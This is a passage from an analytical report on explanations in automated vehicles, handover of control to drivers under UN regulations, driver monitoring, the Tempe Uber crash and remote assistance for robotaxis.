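All these faithfulness results come from research models, some of which anyone can download and edit. The researchers tested them on recorded drives, in simulation or with questions, and none tested a car that customers use. NVIDIA put Alpamayo-R1 in a test vehicle, which drove in city traffic without human intervention. The company shows the model's reasoning at a red light, but doesn't report how far the vehicle drove or how well the reasoning matched the driving on those trips.

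The results may not carry over to commercial systems such as Waymo's, where a vision-language model is only one of several components. An investigator with only a car's recorded text and path could check whether the two agree. To find out whether the cyclist caused the braking, the investigator would also need to rerun the same version of the model with the cyclist removed.

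## What explanations change in people's understanding and behaviour

A driver who hears the explanation "slowing because a cyclist is merging" may feel more at ease, trust the car more, or understand why it is slowing. She may also judge better when to let the car carry on, or brake sooner when it fails to slow. An explanation can have some of these five effects without the others.

Comfort is how the ride feels, and trust is the belief that the car will cope when the person depends on it. Researchers usually measure both with rating scales, but people can feel comfort and trust even when a crash is imminent. Correct understanding means that a person can tell what the system has detected or predict what it will do. People who used OCTET's altered images to identify a planted fault showed this understanding. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's decisions when they are right and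 rejecting them when they are wrong. Better intervention means that the person's own action improves the outcome. Appropriate reliance doesn't guarantee this, because a driver can rightly reject the car's plan but brake too late.

### Accepting right decisions and rejecting wrong ones

Suppose a remote assistant reviews 100 manoeuvres that driverless cars propose, 80 of them safe and 20 unsafe. At first the assistant approves 70 per cent of each group. The company then adds a fluent written reason to every proposal, and the assistant approves 85 per cent of each group.

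| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| System is right (80 cases) | Correct acceptance: up from 56 to 68 | Needless rejection: down from 24 to 12 |
| System is wrong (20 cases) | Harmful acceptance: up from 14 to 17 | Justified rejection: down from 6 to 3 |

The assistant now gets 71 cases right instead of 62, so a study that reported only accuracy would count the explanations as a success. But the assistant is no better at telling safe manoeuvres from unsafe ones, and three more unsafe ones go ahead. If acceptance rises by the same amount Δ for right and wrong decisions, and *p* is the share of decisions that are right, the share of correct outcomes changes by

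Δ × (2p − 1)

This is positive whenever the system is right more than half the time. Anything that makes people agree with the system more often would therefore improve the score, even a green tick beside each proposal. In the example, the company avoids 12 needless rejections but makes three more harmful acceptances. This does more harm than good if approving an unsafe manoeuvre is more than four times as harmful as refusing a safe one.

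An experiment on used-car prices produced much the same pattern. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 judged each listing, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right three-quarters of the time. Half the participants also saw the model's written reasons. They accepted 74.6 per cent of the correct verdicts and rejected 37.7 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 69.9 and 40.0 per cent among people who saw no reasons. The experiment found no sign that the reasons helped people to spot errors, though the difference in rejections could easily be chance and the data don't rule out a modest benefit. One likely cause is that the model also gave reasons for its wrong verdicts.

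In a second comparison, half the participants saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical data alone. They accepted more of the correct overall verdicts but rejected only 35.8 per cent of the wrong ones, down from 41.9 per cent. People seemed to treat agreement between the two verdicts as proof, although the researchers had made it uninformative. In a car, agreement between camera and radar is usually informative, so displaying it might help more than it did here, except when both sensors fail for the same reason.

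Even the group that saw everything judged only 66.9 per cent of the prices correctly. They would have reached 75 per cent by accepting every verdict. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments that similarly found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone.

The kind of help an AI system gives may matter more than the reasons it offers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI model's suggested answers improved by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right and by a statistically uncertain 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

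### Messages about what the car is doing and why

Participants in the used-car study had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing, but drivers rarely have that long. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a 12-kilometre course in a simulator, where the car braked by itself for obstacles and jaywalkers. Each time, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

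In an experiment by Koo and colleagues, students who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason. Among students who did not hear that the car was braking, hearing the reason made no difference. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" on its own made drivers feel that the car had taken charge, so they steered less carefully. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

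Only one of the six safety measures, road-edge excursions, differed between the groups. If the messages had no effect, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of at least one of six independent measures differing this much. The experiment also can't show whether explanations help people judge when to rely on the car, because the car braked only when it should and nobody had to decide whether to let it brake.

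Students rated the car as more intelligent, helpful and reliable when they heard a reason. The study also reports that the combined message made drivers anxious, but this finding is uncertain. In the paper, a higher score means more positive feelings, yet the group described as least positive has the highest score, 15.57. The reported significance level (below 0.001) also doesn't match the test statistic, which corresponds to about 0.02.

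### When the explanation is wrong

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people in the United States simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds. Each participant saw nine scenes, each in three versions that differed only in the car's explanation of its driving. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". The second version gave the wrong reason, a cyclist, and the third also gave the wrong action, merging right.

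| Average rating | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that participants lost confidence in the driving even though it had not changed. But the participants may have been reasoning well. If a car announces a cyclist where there is a pedestrian, its perception software may have confused the two, which could affect its driving on the next trip. If a separate captioning network wrote the announcement, the mistake is much weaker evidence about the driving. A passenger can't tell whether the error came from the perception software or the captioning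 network.

The study's design probably partly explains the size of the effect. Participants saw every scene three times, with two wrong explanations for each correct one, which made the errors hard to miss. Every version also included an explanation, so the results don't show whether a correct explanation is better than none.

A company could avoid such losses of confidence by keeping its explanations vague. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 people three virtual-reality rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the explanations used words such as "vehicle" and "road user", which concealed any classification mistakes. The other two rides had specific explanations. On one of them, 1 of the 22 explanations was wrong, and on the other, 12 of the 24 were, for example because the system had mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist. None of the mistakes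 affected the driving.

When explanations were specific, anxiety averaged 3.93 on a seven-point scale on the ride that exposed many mistakes and 2.79 on the ride that exposed one. It averaged 2.81 on the ride with vague explanations. Perceived safety was 3.86 on the ride with many exposed mistakes and 4.93 on the ride with one. Omeiza and colleagues write in their abstract that vague explanations also made people feel less safe, but their results don't support this. Perceived safety was 4.89 on the ride with vague explanations, and they found no significant difference between that ride and either of the others.

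Whether the extra anxiety is harmful depends on the person's role. One participant had wanted to look at the buildings but kept checking the car's decisions instead. Such checking only spoils the ride for a passenger who can't take over, but a supervising driver is supposed to do it all the time. Vague explanations kept people about as calm as nearly perfect ones, so a company that judged its explanations by passengers' comfort would have little reason to reveal the mistakes.

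### When the system misses a hazard

A harder test of an explanation is whether it helps a driver when the system fails without warning. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) ran this test with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. The car steered and braked under the driver's supervision, but failed to respond to six hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. One group of drivers saw boxes on the windscreen around the objects the system had detected, a second saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran through the hazard, or both.

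Drivers who saw the planned path rated their trust 15.5 points higher than those with no display, and drivers who saw both the path and boxes rated it 20.8 points higher. The average rating was 45.7. Drivers gave these ratings after each failure, so trust was highest among people who had just seen a display based on the system's mistakes. Boxes alone did not significantly raise trust, but they raised drivers' awareness of the situation by 0.61 points, where the average score was 5.2.

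Drivers took over in 85.5 per cent of the failures that the researchers analysed, and no display had a significant direct effect on that rate. A further analysis found an indirect link, in which the displays raised drivers' awareness and more aware drivers took over more often. This is only moderate evidence that the displays help, because drivers rated their own awareness after the event, and someone who had just avoided a crash may have remembered being more alert than they were. But the study was also small enough to miss a useful benefit. The researchers calculated that it had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the displays.

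The boxes are also awkward to use, because the driver has to notice when one is missing. The display helps a driver who is already watching the road and can compare the two.

### Timing, length and workload

In DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan reports that explanations promote trust only if people receive them before the car acts. An explanation that arrives afterwards is also too late for a driver to use.

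Spoken explanations use up much of the time available. At about 150 words a minute, "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds and "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes 2.8 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 56 metres. In Koo and colleagues' simulator, the message and the braking were about a second apart, so with the longer message the car was braking before the driver heard "obstacle". A person would need roughly 12 seconds to hear the 40 tokens of reasoning that Alpamayo-R1 generates in a fraction of a second.

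Adding information to a display can also make drivers less aware of the situation. In the experiment on missed hazards, drivers who saw both the boxes and the planned path were less aware than those who saw only the boxes. Wang and colleagues suspect that the combined display was too crowded. It also produced the highest trust, so a manufacturer that chose between the displays by asking customers how much they trusted the car could pick the one that left drivers less aware.

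Passengers have more time, but don't want to hear about everything. *When2Talk* (2026) tested immediate communication, delayed communication and silence with 41 people in virtual reality. The reasons for their preferences included how serious the event was, what they were doing, whether the information would still be useful later and what silence might mean. A passenger on a phone call may prefer not to hear about a routine lane change, but could take silence after a sudden stop as a sign that the car has failed.

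### What each audience can use

Suppose a car stops because its camera detects a solid object in the lane, although its radar barely registers anything there. The object could be an empty bag. The people involved need different information about the same stop.

| Audience | Useful information | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | "Object ahead, braking", with its position marked on the windscreen | Look at the road and brake, steer or carry on |
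| Passenger in a driverless car | Why the car has stopped and what will happen next | Wait, or contact the company |
| Remote assistant | The question "Is this object solid?", live video and both sensor readings | Answer, or ask for a better view |
| Engineer | Sensor data, object scores, planner costs and a rerun without the object | Find the cause, change the software and test it |

A driver needs to know the car's next action and the hazard, because the driver can check both against the road at a glance. A disagreement between camera and radar would take too long to explain. Passengers differ in what they can check. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) found that some blind and low-vision people described getting into a stranger's car as "blind faith", and concluded that timely explanations and consistent behaviour are critical to keeping their confidence. If a car stops for a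 bag, a sighted passenger can look up and see it, but a passenger who can't see it may have only the car's description, which makes an error harder to discover.

A remote assistant needs to know which fact is in dispute and needs live evidence to settle it. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) points out that people who control vehicles remotely can't feel the forces on the vehicle or hear its surroundings. Unless the vehicle transmits sound, the assistant may miss a siren that any driver would notice. According to the experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), operators first receive and check the vehicle's notification, then connect and assess the situation. If the notification reads "Empty bag ahead, proceed?", the assistant starts with the system's suggested answer. Asking what the object is avoids this, but good wording isn't enough. The car in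 Austin sent its remote agent a plain factual question about the school bus, and the agent answered incorrectly.

Research on remote operators has often focused on how they give commands. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide automated vehicles past road works, where up to four vehicles needed help at once. They compared three ways of directing a vehicle, including setting waypoints for it to follow. Such a comparison can show which controls people use well when handling several vehicles, but not whether an explanation would have improved their decisions.

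The engineer needs the causal trace, which links the sensor data to the stop through each intermediate result. Faithfulness matters most in this explanation, because the engineer will use it to change the software of a whole fleet. A driver can benefit from the message "Object ahead" even if the planner braked for another reason, as long as there is an object ahead.

### From the simulator to the road

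Participants in these experiments knew that something would happen. Drivers in Wang and colleagues' study practised one failure and then met six more in a single drive, whereas a real driver may supervise a system for months before it misses anything, and by then may hardly look at the display. Participants were also in no danger, which could make them either less careful or more willing to let a failing car keep driving.

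Many studies are even further from ordinary driving. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) asked 206 people online to respond to AI-generated pictures of a dashboard and a car cutting in. Their answers show only what they think they would do. In *What's Happening* (2025), 20 students already comfortable with automated driving took simulated rides without explanations, then rides with explanations a day later. Any rise in trust could be due to either the explanations or familiarity.

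The samples were also narrow. The students in Koo and colleagues' study had an average age of 21, and the average in Kaufman and colleagues' study was under 24. None of the four driving experiments with reported results set out to recruit professional drivers. Professionals spend far more time driving and may learn either to use or to ignore a display that confuses a novice.

The researchers also decided in advance when an explanation would be wrong, whereas on the road mistakes are likely to be most common in darkness, heavy rain and unusual scenes, where drivers also find it hardest to see what the system has missed. Wang and colleagues' simulator paused as soon as a driver took over, so it could not show whether the steering or braking that followed would have avoided the hazard.

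A trial on public roads could compare cars with and without explanations and count how often drivers intervene needlessly and how often they miss a failure. It would have to be large, because if a system missed a dangerous hazard once in 10,000 hours, 100 drivers who each used it for 300 hours a year would together encounter only about three such failures a year.

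## Returning control to a person in the vehicle

At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres every second that a fallback user takes to look up, work out what is happening and respond to a transition demand. A supervising driver may get no warning, because a driver-assistance system can fail to recognise a hazard it cannot handle.

### From the transition demand to a stop

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) was the first UN regulation for an automated driving system. It covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane for long periods without input from the driver. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and an amended version has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h since January 2023.

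Suppose a car is driving itself at 130 km/h and approaching the end of the stretch of motorway on which the system may operate. Because this point is known in advance, the system must issue the transition demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if nobody responds. If an unexpected condition, such as sudden heavy rain, exceeds the system's limits, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem.

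The system also has to check throughout the trip that someone is available to respond. It monitors the seat and the belt, and looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must give a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the system issues a transition demand. Someone absorbed in a film can pass this check because it tests whether they are awake and in the seat, not whether they are aware of the traffic.

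The transition demand combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Within four seconds, the system must intensify the demand and add a vibration or another signal the person can feel. Meanwhile, the ADS keeps driving and may slow down. If nobody takes over, it starts a manoeuvre to stop the car, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand unless there is a severe failure. The car switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s².

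| Time after the demand | What happens | Distance travelled from 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The system asks the person to take over | 0 m |
| 4 s | Latest time for the stronger warning | 144 m |
| 10 s | Earliest normal start of the stopping manoeuvre | 361 m |
| 19 s | The car is stationary after braking at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

The last figure adds a braking distance of 36.1²/(2 × 4), or about 163 metres, to the 361 metres before braking. If the car keeps its speed until it brakes, the system must issue the demand at least 524 metres before the end of the permitted stretch.

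A stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposed clarification of the newer Regulation 185, which is not yet in force. Under the proposal, a vehicle that leaves its permitted operating conditions should aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not its automated driving feature relies on a fallback user.

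### When a user is "suitably engaged"

When a fallback user puts a hand on the wheel, the system must still check whether it can stop driving. During a transition demand, Regulation 157 allows it to hand over control when it detects that the user is holding the wheel and is attentive, for example, looking at the road ahead or the mirrors.

Regulation 185 uses the term "suitably engaged" for a user who is ready to receive control. The conditions include touching the steering wheel and looking at the area relevant to driving. In May 2026 the drafters changed "a" driving task relevant area to "the" driving task relevant area, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Guidance proposed with that change divides the area into zones: the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. A user may need to have looked at one zone or several, depending on the feature and the situation. For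 example, a glance at the instruments is weak evidence that a user is ready to take over beside a merging lorry.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and ETSC have proposed dropping the requirement that the user touch the wheel. The user would instead have to be physically positioned to operate the controls and respond appropriately to the transfer of control. The system could also consider whether the user has looked at several relevant areas. An appropriate response is better evidence than contact alone that the person has understood the situation, since a startled person may grab the wheel before looking at the road. But the proposal does not make clear how much a person must do to show this understanding.

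GlobalAutoRegs summarises other changes that the same group submitted for a meeting in Sydney on 6–9 October 2026, none of which is yet a rule. One would require the ADS to end a handover if the user is not suitably engaged when the available time runs out, and then bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition. If the user had started the handover, the ADS could instead resume driving. In either case, it would have to tell the user promptly that the handover had ended and why. This explanation could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding in which the user thinks the car is still driving or tries to drive while it is stopping.

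Another proposal is to transfer control gradually. The ADS would keep the vehicle under safe control until the handover was complete, reducing its steering and braking as the user took over and increasing them again if the vehicle responded unsafely. On a bend, for example, it could keep the car in its lane while the user's first steering movements were too weak. The vehicle would need to show clearly how much the user and the ADS were each controlling, because a user who feels the wheel move may not know whether to resist it.

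The group also wants the vehicle, as soon as the handover procedure begins, to suspend activities that it provides or enables only because the ADS is driving, such as a film on the central screen. This would not affect music or navigation, which drivers may also use when driving manually, and it would not stop someone from reading a book or using their own phone. Regulation 157 already requires a similar suspension for built-in displays.

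Two further proposals would clarify the text. The group says the current wording does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins. Under the proposed wording, an advance notice could prepare the user but would not start the handover. The group is also concerned that readers could think the rules require a handover whenever a user requests one. For features that do not rely on a fallback user, the ADS would have to establish that the person was available before starting the handover.

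According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for a meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026 includes a report on the user-safety provisions.

### How quickly people respond

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 studies. Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, during which a car at 130 km/h travels about 98 metres. Study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations, when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment, and when the warning used sound or vibration. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at another task.

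These averages do not show how much time a system should allow. A manufacturer has to consider slow responders as well as typical ones, and people who respond quickly to an emergency may still respond badly. Draft UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs addresses part of this problem by calling for tests on people with skills and behaviour like those of expected users, not just engineers.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency takeovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. They had 26 people drive on a simulated motorway at 70 mph and asked them at intervals to resume control. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds with no other task and 6.1 seconds after reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. A car at 130 km/h would travel more than 900 metres in 26 seconds, but under the timings in Regulation 157 it could already have stopped by then.

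The long times show that a system cannot treat a typical response time as a limit for everyone, although those drivers may have needed less time than they took, because nothing forced them to hurry. The 10 seconds in Regulation 157 exceed both medians, and the stopping manoeuvre is for people who need longer.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) covered 51 experiments and also considered how well people drove after taking over. Doing other tasks while the car drove itself made takeovers worse, especially when those tasks occupied the eyes or hands. There was weak evidence that having less time to take over also made them worse. Giving people extra information during a takeover had no overall effect. A better design might still help, but these results give little reason to expect that adding an explanation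 to a transition demand will improve the driving.

### Holding the wheel without knowing the traffic

A person can take hold of the wheel long before they know which cars are around them. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane road. The participants then placed the other cars on a plan of the road and judged their speeds. Their placement of the cars improved little beyond 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

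Drivers can take even longer to regain steady control. In a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), *Transition to Manual*, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation switched off.

| Result | Time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover in 129 studies | 2.72 s | 98 m |
| Judgement of where other cars are stops improving noticeably | 7 to 12 s | 253 to 433 m |
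| Judgement of other cars' speed is still improving | 20 s | 722 m |
| Steering becomes stable | 35 to 40 s | About 1.3 to 1.4 km |

The rows come from different experiments, so they are not stages that every driver goes through. Lu and colleagues' participants also had to remember all the surrounding cars, whereas a driver may only need to notice the one stopping ahead. Even so, a person who meets a hand-contact and gaze requirement may have little idea whether a car in the next lane is catching up. A manufacturer that wants the person to change lanes straight after taking over has to allow for this. Given the steering result, the gradual transfer proposed for Regulation 185 could plausibly help, because the ADS could correct unsafe steering for longer.

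### Supervising a system that rarely fails

A supervising driver is supposed to stay aware all the time, so they should not need to regain awareness before taking over. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why this is difficult, using industrial plants and aircraft as examples. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people the parts they could not automate. The operator has to watch a machine that normally works well, then take over when it fails and the task is hardest, with little recent practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

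Her argument also draws on research into vigilance, the ability to keep looking for rare events. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double steps, and their detection rate fell by about 10 to 15 per cent in the first half hour. Roads offer more to look at than a laboratory clock, but a driver can watch a busy road without having any reason to act, because an assistance system handles most of what happens there.

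Research on public roads supports this concern. ETSC's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a study in which drivers became more likely to disengage the longer they used partial automation. They were also more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone than when they drove manually. However, Bocharov (2021) argues in a presentation that assistance can encourage drivers to observe the speed limit and keep a safe distance. Assistance makes driving safer overall only if these benefits outweigh the harm from hazards that less attentive drivers miss.

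Manufacturers monitor drivers with sensors in the steering system and with cameras. A torque sensor in the steering column measures small turning forces from the driver's hands, and a touch-sensitive wheel detects contact. A torque sensor can miss a hand that rests lightly on the wheel, and a driver can sometimes defeat it with a weight. An infrared camera can track the driver's head and eyes and detect when the driver is looking at a phone. According to an evidence review by the University of Leeds, some manufacturers in North America use these cameras in systems that let drivers take both hands off the wheel.

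UN Regulation 171 requires an assistance system to monitor whether the driver is engaged. At normal driving speeds, it must warn a driver who has looked away for five seconds. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 181 metres in that time. If the driver does not respond, the warnings escalate and the system eventually brings the car to a stop. A driver who looks back at the road briefly before each warning could still spend much of the journey looking away unless the system also tracks repeated glances.

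The European Commission distinguishes taking a hand off the controls from cognitive distraction, in which the driver's mind is on another task. Cameras detect cognitive distraction poorly, because a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. ETSC's *Briefing* raises this objection to requiring drivers to remain "visually engaged". GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) records a separate UN regulation on systems that detect signs of fatigue and warn the driver, but an alert driver can also fail to act.

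In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people each supervised a highly reliable car on a test track for about 30 minutes before it failed to respond to a stationary vehicle or a large bag in its path. Twenty-one people (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the obstacle. The researchers had told participants about the system's limits and their duty to supervise, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Many who crashed had expected the car to respond. Lack of visual attention was not the problem for these drivers, and an explanation given in advance had not been enough to change what they expected.

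### The crash in Tempe, second by second

The operator in Tempe was alone in the test car and was not watching the road. The NTSB's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, combines the car's data with video of the operator. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle.

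| Seconds before impact | Software's classification and response | Signal to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other object, stationary and not in the path | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other object, not in the path | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary and not in the path | None |
| 1.5 | Other object, partly in the path; the software plans to steer around it | None |
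| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the path; the software holds back its response | None |
| 0.2 | The car starts to slow | Audible alert |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel and takes control | None needed |

Whenever the software reclassified the woman crossing the road, it stopped using her earlier tracking history to predict her path. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects, although she had been moving steadily. The software had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

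Uber had programmed the one-second delay to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the operator received no signal that the delay had begun. If braking within the permitted limits could no longer prevent a collision, the car was designed only to sound an alert and slow down gradually. When the alert sounded, the car was about four metres from the point of impact.

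The operator looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB found that she would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash if she had been watching the road. It identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one several months earlier. Its managers could review video recordings of operators but rarely did.

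The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, and the Uber operator was watching a programme on her phone, so vigilance decline alone does not explain her inattention. Relying on one person was still a weak safety measure, for the reasons Bainbridge gives. Uber gave her a monotonous task, and the software depended on her in exactly the situations where it had failed.

### Whether an explanation could have come in time

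If the car was travelling at 20 m/s, and she took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 m/s², she would have needed 30 metres to react and 20²/(2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to brake. To stop just short of the collision point, she would therefore have needed the alert about 2.9 seconds before impact.

At that time, the software still placed Herzberg outside the car's path. A faithful explanation of its decision to continue, such as "object beside the road, not in our path", could have reassured the operator about a wrong decision. A message that the software could not settle on a classification would have been more useful, but it would have come amid many harmless changes of classification during ordinary driving. When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, no message could have enabled a driver with the assumed reaction time to start braking before the collision.

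The software could have warned the operator to look up without recognising Herzberg. Under the five-second limit in Regulation 171, a warning about her last glance away from the road would have come at about the time she looked up anyway. EU rules for distraction warnings in new cars set a 3.5-second limit at higher speeds, which would have triggered a warning about 2.5 seconds before impact. On the same assumptions, she could not have stopped in time, but the car would have reached the collision point at about 11 m/s instead of roughly 17 m/s. A monitor that responded to her repeated glances earlier in the trip could have done more.

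Automatic braking could also have helped without a response from the operator. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own collision-avoidance system while its software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash for the NTSB, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations came from the carmaker, and their results depend on how Herzberg would have moved, but they support a separate braking system much more strongly than they support a faster explanation.

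### What drivers miss with assistance systems on the road

NHTSA found long periods of driver inattention in crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. When it closed its investigation in April 2024, it had identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. It could estimate how long the hazard had been visible before impact in 109 crashes. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, including 19 in which it had been visible for at least ten. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's monitoring did not keep drivers engaged enough for what the system allowed them to do.

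In the 59 cases, drivers would have had time to respond if a monitor had warned them to look up. But the selection of crashes does not show that a better message would have prevented them. It also does not show how often attentive drivers prevented a crash, so it cannot establish Autopilot's overall effect on safety.

Ford's BlueCruise, which allows hands-free driving on approved roads, had a limitation that drivers could have learned about before a trip. NHTSA began investigating the system after fatal night-time collisions with stationary vehicles. In January 2025 the agency reported that, at 62 mph or more, the system was designed to suppress responses to stationary objects detected at long range, to avoid braking for false detections. A driver who knows this has a specific reason to watch for stopped cars and can prepare long before one appears. Victor and colleagues' results show why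 telling drivers about such a limitation cannot replace automatic braking.

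## Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

A driverless car has nobody on board to watch for what its software may miss. When its ADS cannot determine how to proceed, the car can send a request to a remote assistant. The assistant usually has more time than a fallback user but knows nothing about the trip until the request appears on the screen.

### One request from start to finish

In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work, and their replies are the fullest public account available. Samuel Wempe of the robotaxi company Motional describes a typical request, in which a car reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. The automated driving system detects the problem, stops the car safely and sends details of the situation and a proposed plan to Motional's centre in Las Vegas.

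Waymo's software matches each request with a free agent from a shared pool who is certified for that type of task. Tasks range from simple ones, such as checking whether the car is clean, to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The agent has not been following the car and must first work out what is happening around it. Motional's agents can use only the exterior cameras and sensors, while Zoox's agents also hear what the car's microphones pick up and see what the car is about to do.

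In Wempe's example, the agent can approve the car's plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to pass the blocked area in an outer lane. The scene may have changed by the time the agent's reply reaches the car. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' answers, Motional's signals take 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to the agent and 80 milliseconds to return. If the agent takes eight seconds to decide, the reply arrives about 8.4 seconds after the cameras recorded the scene, and a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second has moved 42 metres.

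The ADS therefore checks the suggestion against its current surroundings before the car moves. McNamara cites a video in which a Waymo car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make room. The agent then proposed that it rejoin the road, and the car drove on.

The agent then returns to the pool, and the company keeps a session log that investigators may need. If the agent can't resolve the problem, Motional's car stays where it is and the company may send staff to it.

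### From answering a question to driving the car

"Remote support" covers several kinds of intervention, which UN rules do not yet separate clearly. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of one proposal to amend the rules, the text on automated driving refers to remote activities 19 times but defines only remote termination. In October 2026, the United Kingdom proposed four categories in a paper for the UN working group, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The table applies these categories to the main tasks of remote staff.

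| What the remote person does | UK category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the vehicles | Remote fleet management | Notices that a car has not moved for ten minutes |
| Answers a question | Remote assistance | States whether a school bus is showing its stop signals |
| Approves a manoeuvre | Remote assistance | Accepts the car's plan to cross a line and pass a broken-down lorry |
| Suggests a path | Remote assistance | Proposes two lane changes around a blocked area |
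| Steers, brakes or accelerates | Remote driving | Moves a stranded car out of a junction |
| Disables the automated driving feature | Remote termination | Takes a fleet out of service after finding a software fault |

The ADS performs the driving task during all three kinds of remote assistance, but the agent's influence differs. An agent who answers a question supplies a fact and may not realise what the car will do with it. An agent who approves a manoeuvre, as a technical supervisor does under German law, can see the consequence but may be inclined to accept whatever the car proposes. An agent who suggests a path has to work out the manoeuvre, although the ADS can then check much of it for obstacles.

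Remote termination differs in that the feature stays disabled until someone lifts the order, so one decision can affect every trip a fleet would have made that day. The order also does not determine how vehicles already on the road will reach a safe place.

Some remote assistance tools come close to remote driving. Waymo has one for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. McNamara writes that nobody has used the tool outside training and that Waymo has never used remote driving. But an agent who sets a car moving at a fixed speed and steering angle has much more control over its movement than one who answers a question. Under the UK's test, the classification would depend on whether the agent or the ADS performs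 the driving task while the car moves.

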